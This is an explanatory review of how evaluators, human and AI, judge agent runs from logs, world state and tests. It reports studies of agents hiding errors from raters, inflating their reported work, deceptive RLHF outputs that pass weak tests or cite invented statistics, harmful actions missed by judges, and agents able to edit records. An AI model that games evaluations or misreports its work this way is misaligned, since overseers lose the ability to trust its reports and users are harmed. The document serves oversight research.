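Suppose agent H succeeds in 60% of its runs and its errors always appear in the record. Agent D succeeds in 50%, but its record looks clean even when it fails. The rater gives a clean record 0.9 and a record with a visible error 0.

| | Agent H | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of runs with a clean record | 60% | 100% |
| Average score from this rater | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
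| Average score from a rater who knows each agent's habits | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

The rater scores H slightly too low and D much too high, so it prefers the worse agent. Being more suspicious of clean records wouldn't change that. If the rater gave them a score of c instead of 0.9, H would average 0.6c and D would average c, so D would still score higher for any c above zero.

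Even a rater with accurate beliefs about clean records in general would rank the two agents in the wrong order. In 100 runs of each agent, 160 records are clean, and 110 of those runs succeeded. A rater who knew this, but not which agent had produced which record, would give each clean record about 0.69. H would average 0.41 and D 0.69. The mean of those scores is 0.55, which is the two agents' true combined success rate.

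A rater who knew each agent's habits would interpret the same clean record differently. The rater would give it a 1 if it came from H, because it proves success, and 0.5 if it came from D, because it is no evidence either way. The average scores would then be 0.60 for H and 0.50 for D, which are correct. Lang and colleagues prove that the average scores are correct in general if the rater knows exactly how an agent behaves and how its environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and a rater who already knew that D succeeds half the time would have little reason to watch it. This rater also couldn't tell D's good runs from its bad ones, since all of them would score 0.5. An evaluator could learn more about each agent's habits by checking the world state after a sample of its runs.

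### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors that a rater can make about a run:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Each of D's failed runs is worth 0 but scores 0.9. Half its runs fail, so its average overestimation is 0.45. Each of its successful runs is worth 1 but also scores 0.9, so its average underestimation is 0.05. H's average overestimation is 0, and its average underestimation is 0.06.

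The paper uses these averages to define two faults, each relative to a reference agent:

- An agent shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher than the reference agent's.
- An agent shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation and its J are both lower than the reference agent's.

Less underestimation means that the rater recognises more of the agent's good work, but it is a fault when the agent gives up real value to get that recognition. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

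D shows deceptive inflation relative to H. It also narrowly meets the definition of overjustification, even though it explains nothing, because it succeeds less often than H and so gives the rater fewer successes to undervalue. Neither definition refers to motives, so an agent can show "deceptive" inflation without intending to deceive.

The paper's main theorem concerns an agent that is the best possible by the rater's scores but not by true value. It compares this agent with one that is the best by true value but not by the rater's scores. If the same states always produce the same observations, the first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

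1. A rater can't both overestimate and underestimate the same run, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G.
2. Averaged over an agent's runs, this means that average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. For D, 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.90 − 0.50. For H, 0 − 0.06 = 0.54 − 0.60.
3. The agent that is best by the rater's scores has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best agent. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger.
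4. That is possible only if its average overestimation is higher or its average underestimation is lower. With the higher J_obs, more overestimation is deceptive inflation. With the lower J, less underestimation is overjustification.

The argument works for any belief the rater might hold, sensible or not. But it identifies only which kinds of error must be present if training on partial evidence has produced the wrong agent. It doesn't show how often that happens or how large the errors are. Real training also uses limited comparisons and rarely finds the best possible agent.

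### Hidden errors and cluttered logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with simulated agents that install software while a rater sees only the log. In one case the agent is supposed to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on Nvidia graphics cards. The agent can try to install CUDA normally, skip it, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, training favours suppressing the errors.

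In the other case, the agent has to install NumPy, a mathematics package, and a normal successful installation leaves nothing in the log. The agent can instead ask for a long, detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. Installing NumPy normally was the best choice in both tests, but the agent learned to do something else each time. When the simulated rater assumed that a silent log had only a 10% chance of meaning success, the agent learned to produce the long log. When the rater assumed a 90% chance, the agent learned to skip the installation.

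One remedy is to give the learning system information about what the rater can see and what the rater believes. In four simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training with this information found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the rater's choices did not contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

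Outside a simulation, nobody knows a rater's beliefs in this detail. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) point out that people don't assign probabilities to entire sequences of states, and propose modelling beliefs about a few important features instead. If OpenAI's system had modelled raters' belief that the robot hand had grasped the object, it could have credited their praise to grasping. The proposal is still theoretical, and applying it would require finding out what raters believe.

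### Judging harm from the trajectory and from the world state

The theory shows that missing evidence can reverse a ranking, but not how often real records lack evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) approached that question by giving AI judges different views of the same runs. The definition of harm and the reasoning setting were the same throughout, and each comparison used a single judge model. The trajectory judge saw the agent's actions and its account of them. The state judge saw neither, but had read-only tools for inspecting the world the agent had acted in.

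Two of the test environments came from DecodingTrust-Arena, whose tasks are designed to get agents to do harm, such as stealing files or tampering with saved payment cards. The agent worked through a command line in one and a web browser in the other. The third set of runs came from OS-Harm, a collection of 150 recorded computer-use runs that people had labelled as safe or unsafe.

Across the two DecodingTrust environments, the trajectory judge caught 53% of the confirmed harms and the state judge caught about 91%. The union of the two, which counts a run as harmful if either judge does, caught 94%. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge caught 67%, the state judge 64% and the union 77%. The table breaks down the 127 harmful runs on which both judges reached a verdict.

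| Who caught the harm | Command line | Browser | OS-Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| State judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Trajectory judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

In one browser run that only the state judge caught, the agent had replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed that the agent had written a card, but not that it had replaced one. In most of the harmful runs caught only from the trajectory, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. A state judge can also miss deletions. In one run that neither judge caught, the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

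Part of the difference between the environments comes from how the researchers established harm. In DecodingTrust, a separate check of the final state confirmed each harm, so every harm on the list had left evidence that a state judge could find. In OS-Harm, people labelled the runs from their trajectories, so the list omits any harm that the trajectory didn't show. The OS-Harm state judge also couldn't inspect a live machine. It used screens recorded during the run and copies of the original files, so the OS-Harm comparison was between two kinds of recording.

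The trajectory did contain evidence of some of the 33 harms that only the state judge caught. Several of the command-line cases involved copying files to an unexpected folder. The command was in the trajectory, but the trajectory judge rated it harmless. That judge caught 68% of harms at the command line but only 23% in the browser, possibly because a typed command usually makes its effect clear, while a mouse click often doesn't. The 53% therefore includes both harms that the trajectory didn't show and harms that it showed but the judge misclassified. A better trajectory judge could catch some of the misclassified harms.

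Checking the world state also produced more false alarms. Of the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge flagged 6, the state judge 14 and the union 15. The union caught six more harms than the trajectory judge but raised nine more false alarms. Some of these extra alarms may be real harms that the labellers couldn't see, although Setia and colleagues attribute them to the first version of their software. In the DecodingTrust environments neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, all of them harmless.

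A developer could have a person review the runs on which the judges disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 84% of runs and were wrong about 15% of those. Accepting the union's verdict on every run gave an error rate of 20%.

### Giving one judge everything

Setia and colleagues tested a single judge that had both the trajectory and the tools. It caught fewer harms than the union in every environment, with 91% against 93% at the command line, 91% against 95% in the browser and 69% against 77% on OS-Harm. The first two gaps amount to only one or two runs.

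The combined judge also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run on OS-Harm compared with the state judge's 24.1, although both had the same budget. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops investigating on its own. Fewer calls aren't necessarily a fault, since the trajectory already contains some of the information that the state judge has to look for. The paper's abstract reports that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but the paper's detailed counts show this only in the browser.

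The choice of model also matters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on half of OS-Harm, the combined judge caught 23 of 30 harms with 6 false alarms. The union of the separate judges caught 25 with 8 false alarms, which is not clearly better.

Video generation provides stronger evidence of this problem. In tests described in *Don't Read the Log* (2026), AI judges decided whether a generated clip showed a requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug. Three open-weight judges that also received the agent's account of its work accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the event was visibly missing. They also rejected correct clips when the account disagreed with the picture. The leading closed models did not have this weakness. The paper proposes showing a judge only the evidence that can settle the requirement being checked, so a judge of the picture never sees the agent's account.

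Setia and colleagues ran a small test of whether the wording around an action can influence a judge. Agents carried out the same harmful command under five sets of instructions, with six runs of each. In one of the two tasks, the command copied a server log into a folder called "stolen_user_data". The trajectory judge caught three of six harms when the instructions asked the agent for a one-line confirmation, and four of six when they asked for a statement of compliance. It caught one of six when the instructions asked for the statement and also claimed that the work was an authorised procedure in an isolated lab.

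The drop from four to one is inconclusive because the samples are so small. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The state judge caught all 30 harms, as expected, since it never saw the wording. The trajectory judge's explanations provide some further support. They contained words such as "authorised", "as instructed" or "routine" for 27 of the 31 harms it missed across the DecodingTrust environments, though nobody checked this keyword count by hand. A judge should take authorisation into account when it is genuine, but the trajectory judge had no way to check whether it was.

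### Looking beyond the recording

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of judges that gather their own evidence, distinguishes missing evidence about the agent's surroundings from missing background knowledge. Setia and colleagues give an invented example of the first. An agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named, and in the log this looks like a routine internal message. But the group includes an outside address, which a judge would discover only by looking up the members.

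A recorded frame can also be incomplete. It may show the right text in a document without showing whether the agent saved it. *VeriCUA*'s checking system therefore distinguishes between recorded frames, the current screen and stored data, and it can open the file when the screen doesn't settle the question. Wei and colleagues found that AI judges had particular trouble with command-line windows, where much of the output has scrolled out of view by the time of the screenshot.

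However, reading the world state requires a good program. Before automatic repair, the programs Wei and colleagues tested agreed with human verdicts 85.2% of the time, not far above the AI judge's 79%.

A judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict even when the record contains the decisive fact. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a plausible answer that two AI judges scored at 0.85 or higher. The trace of the agent's tool use was enough to show that it had never retrieved the document the answer depended on, and a program that checked for this retrieval gave the answer a score of zero.

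For other questions in Flynt's tests, a judge needs both the trace and outside information. One such question is whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave. An agent could answer "yes" based on a report dated 12 March. To catch that mistake, a judge needs to know which documents the agent used, when each one appeared and who had permission to read it.

### What recordings leave open about other situations

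Like a replay, even a record of every file, screen and command may not show what an agent would do in a different situation. An older experiment with a video game illustrates this problem.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching it, and an observer would probably have thought it was trying to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

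The training runs were consistent with at least three goals: getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. All three lead to the same behaviour when the coin is beside a wall at the right-hand end, so more recordings of such levels could not have distinguished them. The agent's behaviour when the coin was moved counted against the first goal. To distinguish the other two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

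Looking inside the system gave mixed evidence. The training method produces a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, as well as the part that chooses actions. The coin's presence made no significant difference to the critic's estimates, which correctly suggested that the agent had not learned to value the coin. But the estimates were highest next to the wall, so someone relying on them would have expected the agent to stop there.

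Moving the coin doesn't make the results easy to interpret either, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained by a different method turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This is strong evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because an agent whose only goal was to move right would not turn back.

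More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results come from simple game-playing agents, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in this way. But an evaluator can test any agent in the same way, by varying whatever has always stayed the same.

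*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general problem as a theorem. Suppose two agents behave identically in every situation a test covers and differently elsewhere. Any given set of test results is as likely to come from one agent as from the other, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. The theorem assumes that two such agents exist, so it doesn't show that any particular agent would behave differently outside a test. Tests can still find faults and measure how an agent behaves in the situations they cover.

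Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest possible difference between tests and real cases in how often the agent takes any given action. I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, and is zero if they reveal nothing. If I is 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so an action that occurs in 10% of tests could occur in at most 30% of real cases. In CoinRun, the coin's position distinguished training from what came afterwards, since the coin was always at the right-hand end in training and usually elsewhere later.

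An evaluator can bring I close to zero by drawing test cases at random from real work and giving the agent no other sign that it is in a test. The evaluator can then estimate from a finite number of runs how often the agent fails at that work, provided they can recognise the failures. If the work changes, the evaluator needs new runs.

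## Do people and AI judges notice what the record shows?

An evaluator who checks a sample of runs has to recognise the failures among them. In the kettle agent's log, for example, the reader has to notice that the identity check is missing. Psychologists have long studied how people miss things in plain view, mostly using medical scans and images of luggage.

### Rare faults and unexpected ones

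Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If people reviewing agent runs missed bad runs at the same rates, they would miss about 30 of the 100 bad runs in a set of 10,000, while a test on an even mix of good and bad runs would have predicted 7.

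The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary breast-screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in daily work than in the review.

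Detection can fall further when targets are extremely rare. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of radiologists' misses happened because they never looked at the area around the cancer. Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of the rare targets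 to mind wandering.

People can also look directly at something and not notice it because they are looking for something else. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans of 100 to 500 images each. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images with the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

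These miss rates don't transfer directly to agent runs. A reader can look at a log for as long as they want and search it for a word. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that some misses in the laboratory come from a habit of quickly answering "nothing here". That habit should matter less when each verdict follows several minutes of reading. Faults in agent runs also aren't always rare. In the customer-service tests by Yu and colleagues, most runs that passed the outcome check had missed a required step. The prevalence effect is more relevant to rare faults, such as a deleted database in one run out of a thousand.

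The gorilla experiment is most relevant to harmful side effects. An evaluator checking whether an agent booked the right flight may not be looking for a message it sent to the wrong person. Evaluators may still do better than the radiologists did, because the message would affect their verdict, while the gorilla had nothing to do with lung nodules.

### Reviewing a computer-use agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested more directly how well people find an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

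In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in while it worked. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listing a website's tuna appetisers in five of ten, and calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant needed to compare it with the cart to catch the error. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

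Inattention does not explain all of these failures. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, and the full display was always available.

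| Summary | What it contained | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent took sensible steps, but it can hide a mistake in how the agent carried one out. Still, the evidence against flowcharts is weak, because the three percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each type of summary also covered different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

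For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist and assumptions with highlighted evidence, and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong in each case. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

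with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

- When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65).
- Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18).
- When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

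The averages in the paper imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Its small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface but accepted with the new one. The new interface also made people more confident about the errors they missed.

With so few participants, these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large improvement is possible. The effect on confidence is only just distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

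The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick.

### Checking an agent's code

Reviewers might catch more if they could test the agent's work themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they had access to much more evidence than a replay or a log provides.

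The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

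One task was to calculate what a member owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect. The 43 unresolved cases break down as follows:

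- In 6, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual defect.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully.

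In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. An expert could still have found it by reading the faulty code, which was on the screen throughout. Most participants who failed did check something, but their main difficulty was knowing what to check. They overlooked a revealing result much less often.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect takes time, and people who suspect one have a reason to continue, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped on the other tasks.

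The 39% also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Skill seemed to help, as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. This can be a serious mistake, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests.

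### AI judges and the length of a log

A long log can cause problems for AI judges even though they don't get tired. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that some judges that do well on short logs perform near chance on long ones, while others do just as well or better on the long ones.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), judges chose the better of two runs of the same task, so guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than guessing. Very few inputs were that long, because runs averaged about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the category. The judges also had to read two runs at once, which an evaluator can avoid by having them score each run separately.

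Mistakes are harder to locate in longer logs. In *DeFA* (2026), the most accurate method found the exact step where a run went wrong in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130. Some decline is inevitable because longer logs have more steps to choose from. Random guessing would succeed at most 3% of the time on the longer logs. It is easier to judge only whether a run failed than to find where it went wrong.

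*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of long pieces of writing did not consistently do worse as length increased. The pattern differed among its six datasets.

The computer-use recordings collected by Lù and colleagues suggest that length is often not the main reason a recording is hard to judge. Recordings in the harder part of their benchmark had a median of 122 steps, compared with 118 in the easier part. The judge had to find the detail in which each bad run differed from the instruction, such as the pentagon in place of a triangle. The evidence usually lay earlier in the recording than the final screenshot, and a judge given only the instruction and that screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

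Showing a judge more of the recording doesn't always help. When GPT-5.5 could choose what to inspect, it opened an average of 12 screenshots per run and scored 80.9% on the harder part. When it received all the screenshots at once, at reduced size, it scored 68.6%. Qwen 3.6 27B did better when it received everything at once, scoring 77.6% compared with 70.4% when it chose for itself. The software around each model also differed between the two conditions, so screenshot selection may not fully explain these gaps.

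Even GPT-5.5 had trouble spotting harmful side effects. It correctly identified only 24% of the runs that had one, compared with 78% of the runs that missed their main goal. To be counted as correct, it had to both reject the run and name the right kind of mistake, so it may have rejected more of these runs for other reasons.

A judge that misses more faults in long logs can also rank agents wrongly. Suppose two agents each fail in 20% of runs, but one produces short logs and the other long ones. If a judge catches 90% of failures in the short logs and 60% in the long ones, and raises no false alarms, it would report failure rates of 18% and 12%. The agent with longer logs would look more reliable even though both fail equally often. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an evaluator can't measure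 them on one agent and assume they hold for another.

### Would more time or a checklist help?

There is little evidence that giving people more time is enough on its own to make them miss less. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In the coding study, more time would probably have done little for someone who kept rerunning the supplied example.

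Telling the reviewer what to look for is more promising, at least for AI judges. Xu gave seven AI judges short exchanges in which an assistant might have revealed another customer's data. In the most obvious cases, the value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The judges averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy on these cases, and 83.8% when they were also told to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and newer models might need less help.

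The evidence that checklists help people is weaker. The specification checklist did best in the second Microsoft study, but the interface based on it did not help participants catch more errors in the third. Leaving each item unticked until the reviewer has checked it might help. A checklist also directs attention only to the problems its author thought of, so a list of nodule types would not have helped the radiologists see the gorilla.

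Highlighting evidence has a similar limitation. If the software highlights the wrong passage, a reviewer may check that passage carefully and miss the fault somewhere else. Highlighting can still save people from searching through a crowded screenshot, and some participants in the Microsoft study valued that. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns long logs into reports linked to their sources, so a reader can check a summary against the original passage. But the paper also warns that AI scanners can overstate their confidence and that people can read too much into the results.

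### Sampling and inserted faults

Sampling can leave time to review each chosen run properly, though it doesn't make reviewers more attentive. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample in which the evaluator knows each run's chance of selection. This gives an estimate of how often an agent fails without assuming that the AI judge is equally accurate on every agent. The estimate still depends on the people doing the audit, and a small sample will probably miss a rare disaster.

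A detector can help people notice rare faults by making them more common among the logs people read. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 109 of 10,000 logs, including nine of the ten with deleted databases. Deletions therefore rose from 0.1% of all logs to about 8% of the flagged ones. If the prevalence effect applies to log reading, people should be more likely to notice a deletion among the flagged logs. The tenth deletion would be harder to find than before, because it would be the only one among almost 9,900 unflagged logs.

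Another approach is to insert known faults, either to keep reviewers alert or to measure how much they miss. Evidence that this keeps them alert is mixed. Short periods when targets were common helped in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

In the coding study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks visibly. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. However, the second group contained only six people, and participants overall did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

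The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that improvement. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks were more often relevant to the defect.

Inserted faults are more clearly useful for measurement. Suppose an evaluator adds 20 logs with known faults to a collection and the reviewers catch 12, along with six real faults. If they are equally good at spotting both kinds, they catch about 60%, so the collection probably contains about ten real faults:

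6 / (12/20) = 10

With 20 inserted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between about 7 and 17. Inserting more faults would narrow this range, but inserting too many would make faults common enough that reviewers became unusually alert. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their cases slowly.

The same method works for AI judges, provided the test pairs faulty runs with clean ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) creates these pairs by putting faults into correct runs. Without the clean runs, a judge can seem to detect faults when it doesn't. For example, a judge that flags 30 of 100 faulty runs appears to catch 30% of the faults, but if it also flags 30 of the same runs without the faults, it hasn't detected anything. *trajectory-judge* also records whether each fault was visible in what the judge received.

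Inserted faults have to resemble real ones if they are used to estimate how many faults a person or AI judge catches. A missing identity check is harder to spot than an error message, so a reviewer who catches every inserted error message may still miss most of the skipped checks. The estimate will also be too high if training has taught the agent to make its faults look like good work.

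## Do agents learn to look better than they behave?

An agent's faults can look like good work for several reasons. Training can favour whatever raters approve of, including errors they fail to spot. The agent's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced it. An agent with enough access can also change the record. These problems need different remedies. A more accurate reward would improve the training, for example, but it wouldn't protect a log that the agent can edit.

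### Training on raters' approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing. They compared small language models before and after this training on two kinds of task:

- **Reading.** The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice.
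- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. An average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct.

For reading, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's verdicts on arguments like these, and another on a reward learned from users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to learn a reward. People in a pilot study had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

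Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question. The ten programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
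|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the reward based on general preferences. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases were about 59% and 62%. Lang and colleagues call the combination of more approval and more overrating "deceptive inflation".

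The false positive rate can rise even if errors haven't become more convincing. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half contain obvious errors, which raters approve 20% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they approve 70% of the time. Raters therefore approve 45 of the 100. If training corrects 40 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, they approve 37 of the remaining 60, or 62%. The rate has risen, although raters approve fewer wrong answers. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

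The time limit was severe. Most people need more than ten minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before the model was trained, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing between two answers would be wrong 50% of the time. After the model was trained on verdicts about arguments, raters did worse than guessing. The result is weak evidence of what someone would miss with an hour to check the passage.

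The programming raters had better tools, but the trained model's errors were harder to catch with them. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the rater tried, yet it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the model's earlier program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made raters more dependent on their tests. Raters put in at least as much effort as before, averaging 558 seconds per program compared with 540.

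On the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their errors misled people far less often.

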